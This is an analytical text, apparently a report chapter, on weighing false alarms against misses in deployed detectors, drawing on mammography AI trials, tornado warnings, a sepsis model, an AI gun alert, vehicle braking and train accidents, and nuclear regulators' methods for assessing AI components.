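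Some accident reports suggest that years of false alarms wear down even well-trained staff, but short experiments cannot test this. At airports, software inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage during normal shifts. A plant could similarly insert recorded faults into the data its staff see, at unannounced times, to measure how many true alarms they act on. It would have to make sure that no test could trigger a real shutdown and that staff did not start to assume every alarm was a test.

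## Records of detectors in use, from screening programmes to accident reports

Hospitals, weather services and transport systems have years of records of detectors in use, but few of these records include a comparison with having no detector.

A randomised trial assigns cases by chance to either the detector or the usual practice and compares the outcomes, which gives the net effect without separate estimates of the four harms. The result holds for one setting, with its own base rate, staff and existing safeguards. Studies that follow clinics before and after they install a detector are easier to run, but the clinics may have changed in other ways over the same period. Researchers have studied breast cancer screening software both ways, and the older and newer products gave opposite results.

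### Mammography with older and newer software

US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for screening mammograms in 1998. The software marks suspicious spots on the X-ray, and a radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Clinics adopted it quickly, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

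In *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed computer-aided detection during those years. Afterwards, their false positive rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and their biopsy rate by a fifth, but they found almost exactly as many cancers as before.

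The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer software by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

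The table combines figures from Fenton and colleagues, Hernström and colleagues' 2025 analysis of MASAI screening results, and the 2026 paper on MASAI's final results.

| Measure | US, before CAD | US, after CAD | Sweden, two radiologists | Sweden, AI-supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women recalled | about 10% | about 13% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 12.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
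| Share of recalled women with cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% | 25.5% | 30.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.15 | 4.20 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | – | – | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The American and Swedish sensitivities are not comparable, because Fenton and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within one year of a mammogram, while the Swedish researchers followed women for about two years.

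In the American clinics, CAD came with about 30 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The small rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply about 600 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The radiologists' AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.871. A 2011 follow-up study also found more recalls, with no gain in sensitivity. But only seven facilities in the 2007 study installed CAD, all by their own choice, and some of their radiologists may still have been learning to use it.

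### What the Swedish trial measured

The main outcome of MASAI was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers on the earlier X-ray, while others grew so fast that no reader could have seen them there.

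AusDoc's news story *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes the result as a reduction, while HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) makes the weaker claim that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. The weaker claim is right, because the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and numbers that small are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer of the more aggressive subtypes among the interval cancers, but those percentages are based on even smaller counts.

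The evidence for better detection at screening is stronger. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, and raised only about seven more false alarms. Fewer misses with practically the same false positive rate would be an improvement however a patient weighed the two errors. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

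The extra detections are harder to value. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. Treating those is an induced risk, even though the alarm correctly identified a cancer. Counts of interval cancers cannot show how many of the 65 were of each kind, and deaths from breast cancer take many more years to accumulate.

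### Why the sign changed

Better software is probably part of the explanation. Older CAD products mostly looked for features that engineers had specified in advance, such as clusters of bright specks, and marked many harmless spots. With about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms, nearly all of those marks were false. The Swedish system's developers instead trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

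The clinics also used the two systems differently. American radiologists were supposed to read a mammogram before looking at the CAD marks, and not to drop a concern because the software had left it unmarked, so CAD could add recalls but could hardly remove any. In MASAI, the score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. A low score saved a reading, which made the absence of an alarm useful, and the highest score brought in a second radiologist who could help decide whether a recall was necessary.

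The baselines also differed, since the American study compared CAD with ordinary practice in clinics where usually one radiologist read each mammogram, while MASAI compared AI support with two. A British trial of 31,057 women shows how much this matters, because it gave the older software a task much closer to the Swedish one. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The single reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and recalled 3.9% of the women, while the two readers found 87.7% and recalled 3.4%.

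The older software came close to replacing a second reader, with a few more recalls, although it had made results worse when American clinics added it to their existing practice. The newer software did better than two readers. No study varied the software, the workflow and the baseline one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. A hospital that bought the Swedish system but used it to put extra marks on every mammogram could not assume it would get the same results.

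### Tornado warnings and later casualties

A trial that ends after one or two rounds of screening also provides little evidence of how false alarms affect later responses. Weather services have records long enough to study this effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, combined records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the share of recent warnings in each affected area that had no tornado, which is one minus precision.

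Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings were false alarms. After the researchers adjusted for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they changed how they defined the areas and the period of recent warnings.

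This is the cry-wolf effect that psychologists have produced in the laboratory, measured here in casualties. It also shows how a false alarm can do harm yet look harmless in a four-term sum. On the day of a false tornado warning, people lose an hour and nobody is hurt. The harm comes months or years later, during a real tornado that forecasters did warn about, so it counts towards $h_{TP}$. An analyst who estimated $h_{FP}$ only from the day of the false alarm would leave it out.

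Simmons and Sutter inferred the effect from casualties, without observing who took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the statistics did not capture. Their study compares areas with better and worse warnings, rather than areas with and without warnings, so it doesn't suggest that people would be safer if forecasters stopped issuing them.

The researchers found that longer lead times reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by changing its threshold, either to detect more tornadoes with more false alarms or to reduce false alarms and miss more tornadoes. It would need forecasts with fewer errors of both kinds. The share of warnings that were false alarms did fall somewhat over the period, and the researchers credit that fall with reducing deaths by 4% to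 11%.

### Alert counts without outcomes

Many field studies count a detector's errors without recording how those errors affected people. The best-known example concerns a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it before outside researchers had published much about its accuracy.

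In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the threshold they used, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), with a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%.

The model's value over existing care was lower than either figure suggests. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Doctors had already acted for the other 660, so an alert could have prevented little or no harm, and $h_0$ and $h_{TP}$ were almost the same for them. The hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each patient who could have benefited from one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of an unneeded alert and the benefit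 of earlier antibiotics, neither of which the study measured.

Epic has since changed the product those figures describe. In 2022 it released a second version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. STAT reported that the new version also relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, a signal that tends to produce correct alerts too late to be useful. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also effectively gives each hospital its own detector. A hospital can therefore learn little from a good result elsewhere until it has repeated the test on its own patients, including the comparison with what its doctors already notice.

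In December 2022, a trial version of a network monitor at Swisscom, the Swiss telecommunications company, began watching 16 customer connections. *A Framework for a Network Anomaly Detection Architecture* (Graf, Du and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, reports 20 service disruptions and 52 false positives from the trial. The false positives occurred because the database sometimes fell behind real time and because the software compared traffic with the previous week's even when the two weeks were not comparable.

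If the monitor caught all 20 disruptions, its precision was 28%. The draft doesn't state how many the monitor missed. It lists how many of six monitored quantities detected each disruption, but the list adds up to only 19.

There were 2.6 false alarms for each disruption, so the monitor was worthwhile if earlier warning of a disruption saved more than 2.6 times the harm of a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet when engineers are watching 16 connections. In June 2024 Swisscom introduced a new version that watches more than 13,000. If the 52 false alarms were spread over the whole period from December 2022 to the July 2026 draft, the same rate per connection would produce about 32 a day across the larger network. Swisscom may well have reduced the rate since, and Graf and colleagues say work on better traffic profiles is under way, but they give no error counts for the larger system.

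Anjum (2026), in *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, complains that the Swisscom draft has no framework for judging whether 20 against 52 is acceptable or improving. He proposes that operators keep the data behind past alarms, run each new version of a detector on exactly the same data and, for comparison, publish the F1 score of a detector that flags everything. In his own tests, three autoencoders had an F1 score of 0.582, the same as flagging everything, although their AUCs were between 0.17 and 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

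These rules would help operators compare versions of a detector, but not decide whether 52 false alarms are acceptable.

### Harm from false alarms: a gun alert and needless braking

Incident reports supply the detail that such counts lack. Investigators can reconstruct, often to the second, how an alarm or a missing alarm led to harm. But they start from cases that went wrong, so their reports rarely state how many alarms passed without trouble, and an accident that a detector prevented seldom leads to a report. Incident reports can show that a term of the four-term sum is larger than zero, and why, but not its yearly total.

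Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a system called Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025 it flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
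| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at the student, made him kneel and handcuffed him. He later went into therapy.

Trained reviewers recognised the false alarm within two minutes, which should have ended the matter under the school system's procedure. But the software also sent the alert to other people for information only. The Baltimore Banner, quoting the report of Maryland's Inspector General for Education, says that 15 people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming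 in on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

Each extra recipient of an alert increases the chance that someone will act on it after the reviewers have dismissed it. If each of 15 recipients had a one in 10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, that would happen about once in every 670 cancelled alerts. The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. Most false alarms therefore take up only a minute or two of a reviewer's time, but a very few could lead to a death, so an estimate of $h_{FP}$ based on typical cases would miss nearly all of the harm.

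The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Inspector General also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A company spokesperson attributed the original error to the lighting on the bag, while the Inspector General's report attributes it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias, a conclusion the student's grandfather disputes.

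A few weeks later, an alert at nearby Parkville High School led police to move students and search the building, as WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports. They found no weapon. A county councilman who examined the system said officials had shown him cases in which it helped prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement gives no number or details, so nobody outside the school system can work out the net effect.

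There is more data on cars that brake for no reason, because US regulators collect complaints from drivers. The table lists three investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The two Honda inquiries concern automatic emergency braking, and the Tesla inquiry concerned sudden slowing under cruise control or the company's driver-assistance systems.

| Vehicles and date of figures | Vehicles covered | Reports | Reports alleging a crash |
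|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V, February 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, April 2024 | more model years | 1,294 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, January 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, June 2026 | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 |

The Accord and CR-V inquiry began with the figures in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022). When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry two years later, drivers' complaints alone alleged 31 crashes, and reports from all sources described 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. Honda suggested some customers had misunderstood the limits of the braking system, but many drivers said dealers could not reproduce the fault or had told them the car was working normally. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the same dispute over the Insight and Passport.

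The number of reports is a poor guide to the harm. Tesla drivers' cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and the drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the Tesla inquiry without action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed (*ODI Resume*, 2026). If the reports captured every crash, no crashes in 25,900 incidents would put the chance of a crash per incident below about 1 in 8,600, at 95% confidence. About one in 42 of the Accord and CR-V complaints alleged a crash.

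That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two faults. Most of the Tesla reports came from the manufacturer's own records, while the Honda figure covers people who complained to a regulator, which drivers are more likely to do after a crash. Still, a false alarm that slows a car gently and lets the driver override it should do much less harm than one that brakes hard. The braking model described earlier gave every false braking event the same severity, a third of the severity of a missed braking event. Field reports suggest that designers can reduce this severity without changing the false positive rate.

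None of these figures shows whether emergency braking makes driving more dangerous overall, because drivers do not file complaints about crashes that their cars prevented. NHTSA's administrator says that the technology "prevents countless crashes", which is plausible but not a count. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet a stricter braking standard, and asked for data on false-positive braking and its risks. Preliminary tests had found that 2025 model-year cars still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. If carmakers fix those misses by lowering the threshold for braking, false alarms will rise.

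### Misses created by suppressing false alarms

Designers worried about false alarms can delay the response or switch off the alarm where it causes the most trouble. Both measures reduce $n_{FP}$ but can turn a detection into a miss.

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had responded in its 2019 report. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

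Uber's software detected the hazard 1.2 seconds before the impact, then took no evasive action for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms were making its cars brake or swerve hard for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. With 0.2 seconds left before the impact, the software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently, because it was designed not to brake hard when that could no longer prevent a collision.

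Immediate braking would not have prevented the collision, but it could have reduced the force of the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour when the software detected the danger. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared for the whole 1.2 seconds would have slowed it to about 24 miles per hour, instead of the 39 at which it hit the woman.

Uber relied on the operator to catch what this design missed, but the operator was looking at a mobile phone. The NTSB found that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed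 to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. Uber's system should therefore be compared with an ordinary Volvo that has a driver and working emergency brakes. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause.

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Air traffic controllers there had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which uses radar data to alert them when an aircraft is too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had disabled it within 54 nautical miles of the airport because it had produced many nuisance alarms. The system covered a radius of only 55 nautical miles, so it worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide.

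In its 2000 report, the NTSB calculated that the original system would have alerted the controller about a minute before the crash, early enough to warn the crew. It blamed the accident mainly on the captain's poorly executed approach and the other crew members' failure to challenge it, and listed the FAA's inhibition of the warning system as a contributing factor.

The FAA had, in effect, raised the threshold so high near the airport that sensitivity there was zero. This removed the false alarms, but also the protection in the area where aircraft have to fly low. The FAA could have adjusted the warning altitudes to suit the local terrain and flight paths, which would have removed many nuisance alarms and kept most of the real ones. An FAA inspection noted the inhibition in 1995, but nobody corrected it. An inhibited alarm is easy to forget because a working alarm is also silent when there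 is no danger.

In both cases, the investigators established that the designers had suppressed false alarms without making sure that anything else would catch the misses. Neither report shows that suppression is always a mistake. Without it, Uber's test cars might have injured other people by braking hard on busy roads, and controllers at Guam might have stopped listening to an alarm that sounded all day. The investigators had no count of the accidents that suppression prevented.

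### A real alarm among thousands

Operators can also miss an important alarm even when they leave every alarm switched on. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Metro's trains ran automatically, and electrical circuits in the track detected which sections were occupied and signalled this to the control system. The circuit under the stopped train had failed to detect it, so the control system treated the section as empty and sent the following train a command to keep going. The driver applied the emergency brake after the stopped train came into view, too late to prevent the collision.

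The NTSB found that the circuit had been failing since maintenance work five days earlier. Software in Metro's control centre compared the circuits' readings with the expected movement of trains and raised an alarm when a circuit appeared to miss one. It had detected the problem, but it raised thousands of track circuit alarms a week across the network. Most cleared by themselves, and staff had come to treat them as a normal part of the job.

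In the four-term sum, the alarms about the Fort Totten circuit are true positives, and a test of the software's sensitivity would have counted them as correct detections. But nobody acted on them, so the harm was the same as if the software had missed the fault. In the tornado case, by contrast, people knew about each warning and may have chosen to disregard it. Metro's staff had little chance of picking out the alarm that mattered, because the software gave dangerous failures and momentary glitches the same low priority. If the software had used the data it already had to rank circuits by how often they had lost a train, this one would have moved up the list within hours.

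The accident also shows that a record without collisions is weak evidence that a detector works. In 2005, near Rosslyn station, another faulty circuit had failed to detect a train, and drivers prevented a collision only by braking by hand. Metro's engineers then developed a better test for finding such circuits, but four years later Metro was still not using it across its network.

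## How safety assessors judge a detector when its error rates are uncertain

Assessors often lack the numbers that the four-term sum needs, but someone still has to decide whether a plant may install the detector. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that nobody yet had a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail as part of a larger system. Engineers can count a detector's errors on test data, but they can't show that the same rates will hold for faults unlike the ones they tested, or after they retrain the model.

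### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood classes on one axis and severity classes on the other. An assessor who doesn't know whether a detector will miss 0.2 or 0.5 anomalies a year may still be confident that it will miss between 0.1 and 1, and can choose a likelihood class on that basis. The assessor does this for each of the four outcomes, weighs them together, and compares the result with the risk of having no detector.

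Suppose the example plant uses these classes:

| Rank | Likelihood (events per year) | Severity (units of harm per event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 5 to 50 |
| 4 | Over 10 | Over 50 |

Many organisations multiply the two ranks to get a score. The next table compares the scores with the harm calculated earlier for the detectors whose false positive rates are 1% and 2%. It omits correct silence, which does no harm in this example.

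| Event | Likelihood × severity | Score | Harm per year, 1% detector | Harm per year, 2% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 3 × 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| False negative | 2 × 3 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| False positive | 4 × 1 | 4 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| Any anomaly, with no detector | 3 × 3 | 9 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

False alarms get the lowest score of the three outcomes, although they do the most harm. Their score stays at 4 when their number doubles, because the top likelihood class has no upper limit. The matrix therefore gives the same scores to a detector that lowers the plant's risk and one that raises it.

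Combining the scores by adding them or by comparing only the highest doesn't help, because each method gives the wrong answer for one of the detectors. If the assessor adds the scores, each detector gets 16, against 9 for having no detector, so both look harmful. If the assessor compares only the highest scores, each detector gets 6, against 9 for having no detector, so both look beneficial.

The ranks only put events in order. Each step up either scale means roughly ten times as many events or ten times as much harm, so rank 4 represents far more than twice as much as rank 2, and sums of these scores have no fixed meaning. The scores also depend on how the assessor groups events. If engineers sorted the 88 false alarms into ten equally common types, each type would occur about nine times a year and score only 3.

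A matrix is still useful for finding hazards that need more attention, and adding classes at the top of the likelihood scale would put 88 and 175 false alarms a year in different classes. But the assessor has to turn the classes back into quantities to compare the detector with the baseline.

### Working with ranges

Suppose the plant's engineers have the test results described earlier, which put the sensitivity between 55% and 99.7% and the false positive rate between 0.6% and 1.5%. They judge that a false alarm does between 0.05 and 0.2 units of harm, and they are confident about the other inputs. The yearly harm is about 7 units if every uncertain input has its best value and about 41 if every one has its worst. The baseline of 20 is between these, so the engineers can't tell from this evidence whether to install the detector.

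The engineers could then have staff check a second gauge before acting on an alarm, so that a false alarm might do at most 0.02 units of harm. The worst case would fall to about 17.4 units, which is below the baseline, even if the engineers learned nothing more about the error rates. This assumes that the extra check neither delays the response to a real anomaly nor leads staff to dismiss one, and that future faults resemble those in the test.

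American reviewers have tried a more qualitative approach. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock safety submission for software that monitors a sodium purification system, and Sandia National Laboratories developed the framework for evaluating it. The software compares sensor readings with a physics model and ranks the possible faults by probability. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a four-level scale for judging whether such a submission is ready for review. The lowest level for performance means that nobody has addressed it. The second requires tests on a broad benchmark, the third requires tests on the specific task, and the fourth requires tests with the end user and a strong estimate of uncertainty.

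These levels grade the evidence about a detector, so a high level doesn't mean a low risk. Engineers could show beyond doubt that a detector has a false positive rate of 2%, and the detector would still make the example plant less safe. The mock review did ask how the applicant had set the detection threshold and what performance would be good enough for deployment. Vilim and colleagues conclude that the required accuracy should be based on how the detector affects the safety of the whole system, but they leave that calculation to future work.

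The US regulator has also explored ways to decide how closely to examine a monitor. NRC (2026) lists four factors: how much the monitored equipment matters to safety; whether the monitor describes, diagnoses or predicts; what could happen if the monitor fails; and how well proven the technology is.

The consequences of a failure are easy to underestimate. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends doing some jobs less often. The AI has no safety function, but less maintenance could cause more unnecessary turbine trips, each followed by a reactor trip, and so place more demands on the reactor's safety systems.

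### Tolerable risk and ALARP

British nuclear operators must make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since a Court of Appeal judgment in 1949, this has meant taking every available safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Operators must meet this standard even when a risk is already tolerable.

Adelard's March 2026 study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out three claims an operator can make about an AI component: that the rest of the system tolerates any failure of the AI, that other equipment or people will stop a failure from causing harm, or that the AI may cause harm but prevents more serious risks. Different hazards in the same plant may need different claims.

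An operator can support the first claim by limiting what the AI can do. For example, if an AI can only adjust a valve within a range that engineers have shown to be safe, its mistakes can't create an immediate hazard. Adelard accept that such limits help show that the risk is tolerable, but point out that a random number generator with the same limits would be equally safe. To show that the risk is ALARP, the operator also has to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

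An anomaly detector can only raise an alarm or stay silent. The same is true of a detector that raises alarms at random, so the operator still needs evidence that the alarms are useful.

Comparing the AI with alternatives can change the decision at the example plant. Suppose a conventional alarm, which sounds when any of a few readings passes a fixed limit, catches 60% of anomalies and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If staff rely on it as much as they would on the AI, the yearly harm is about 14.5 units, compared with 15.2 with the AI and 20 with neither. The AI lowers the risk, but the conventional alarm lowers it more, so choosing the AI would be hard to justify as ALARP unless the conventional alarm were far more expensive.

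Adelard think an AI that is only slightly better than the existing system, and only for some inputs, is unlikely to pass this test, especially if it adds serious new hazards. They also say that assessors should not treat the confidence value many models produce with each answer as a probability, or use it in reliability calculations, even when other numbers are missing.

Adelard also advise against relying heavily at present on out-of-distribution detectors like the one in the emergency braking study. They want the hazard analysis to consider what would happen if these detectors failed.

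### Comparing options over a plant's life

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before the company asks for approval. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommended introducing AI in phases to build confidence and experience. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a second project, which examined AI for inspecting welds and for sorting and measuring nuclear waste. The project's findings are not a formal regulatory position. Both applications use models trained on labelled images, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors, but the same questions about misses and false alarms apply.

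ONR wants operators to compare the benefits and risks of AI with those of other options over the system's whole lifetime. Suppose the example plant's detector starts with a false positive rate of 2%, and engineers take two years to reduce it to 1%. Over 20 years, the detector adds 7.8 units of harm in the first two years and prevents 86.4 in the other 18.

The plant can't simply offset the early harm against the later benefit. ONR expects operators to keep risks tolerable and ALARP while they are still learning how a new system behaves, and suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during that period. For the first two years, the plant could record the detector's alarms without showing them to the control room staff. This would avoid the 7.8 units of harm and give the engineers a good estimate of the false positive rate, although they would see only about four real anomalies.

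ONR also notes that risk assessment is harder when nobody has fully specified what the AI should do. This particularly affects anomaly detectors, because engineers often choose them when they can't list every fault in advance. Assessors may then disagree about whether an alarm was false, as well as how much harm it did.

For the weld inspections, one AI component would sort X-ray images into those with defects and those without, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI finds an actionable defect, but only a sample of the rest. The target, which is the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

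A sample check gives limited protection against misses. If 20 out of 1,000 images show actionable defects and the AI finds 90% of them, it misses two. A radiographer who checks a random tenth of the images the AI did not flag would find one missed defect in about every five batches of 1,000.

The target covers only misses. ONR says the developers have trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so those tests can't measure how often the system would flag a sound weld. ONR describes the balance between the two errors as a possible trade-off between efficiency and safety, since false positives cause extra work and misses leave defects in place. But the extra work may also carry safety risks, because workers who cut out and replace a sound weld after a false alarm could introduce a new defect.

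In the waste-sorting case, the existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should find, and a separate gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items it picks out. Checking only those items can expose false positives but not the items the AI missed. Because the manual process makes no sorting errors, the safety case for the AI has to rest on other benefits, such as keeping workers away from radiation. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous sorting could also save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs.

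### A mock safety case for an anomaly detector

The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project has examined a case closer to the example plant, an AI that looks for anomalies in live reactor data. This first cycle ran from August to October 2025 (OECD NEA, 2025). The participants wrote a description of the system and a mock safety case, then discussed both in two workshops. About 30 people attended the Toronto workshop, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

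The participants concluded that explaining the AI's output is not enough when a failure could have serious safety consequences. A clear explanation may help an operator judge whether an alarm is false, but it cannot help when the detector misses an anomaly and raises no alarm. According to the OECD NEA, the participants also wanted redundant barriers, evidence that the training data were reliable and representative, and AI systems that provide justifications assessors can quantify and audit. The agency's summary sets no acceptable rate for misses or false alarms.

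Nuclear News reports that the participants' suggestions included checking the AI's output against a physics model or a set of fixed rules. Suppose the example plant acts on an alarm only if a physics model agrees, and the model agrees with 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 72%, but false alarms fall from about 88 a year to nine, and the yearly harm drops from 15.2 units to 11.6.

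However, the physics model may reject alarms about faults that its designers never considered, which are the faults an anomaly detector is meant to catch. The plant could reduce this problem by sending uncorroborated alarms to an engineer instead of discarding them.

### Medical devices and functional safety

Manufacturers of medical devices use a similar method. The third edition of ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, requires manufacturers to estimate the probability and severity of each possible harm. If they can't estimate a probability, they must list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate the risk. They must also check whether their safety measures create new hazards, and weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits. In 2023, American and British standards bodies published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine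 learning (AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971), which covers excessive trust by users, among other topics.

Assessors can handle an unknown probability by assuming the worst. The 2006 first edition of IEC 62304, a medical software standard, required manufacturers to assume that a software failure would occur if it could cause a hazard. For the example plant, this assumption gives 28 units of harm a year, as calculated earlier for a detector that never alarms, plus the harm from any false alarms. The 8 units above the baseline come entirely from reliance on the detector. An assessor might overlook them by assuming that a failed detector leaves the plant as it was.

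Functional safety engineering deals with systems that must act correctly to prevent accidents, such as automatic shutdowns. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI by how it is used in or near these systems. One category covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. An anomaly detector that runs alongside a shutdown system would usually fall into this category. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, and the standards bodies have since worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

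### Can existing safeguards make up for weak evidence?

The lack of a reliable failure probability supports a strict rule that the detector gets no safety credit, meaning that the safety case can't count on it to reduce risk. CNSC, ONR and NRC come close to this position when they say it is difficult to trust an AI component to perform a function with any level of integrity. They suggest the integrity may have to come from the surrounding system. Under this rule, an operator can't use an optimistic test result to justify removing a proven safeguard.

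Assessors can't decide whether to install the detector as an addition by assuming that it catches nothing, though. If they assume this of the example plant's detector but still count its false alarms, the yearly harm is 28.8 units even if staff keep up all their old checks. Any detector with harmful false alarms would fail this test, and every detector would pass if assessors left out the false alarms as well.

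Under a more permissive rule, assessors accept weaker evidence for a detector if all existing safeguards stay in place. The reasoning is that a miss then leaves the plant no worse off than before, while a true alarm gives staff extra time. Adelard and the regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC all accept that some AI failures may be tolerable. The regulators' joint paper gives the example of a machine that replaces workers in a hazardous process, where the reduction in radiation dose could far outweigh the risk of a failure.

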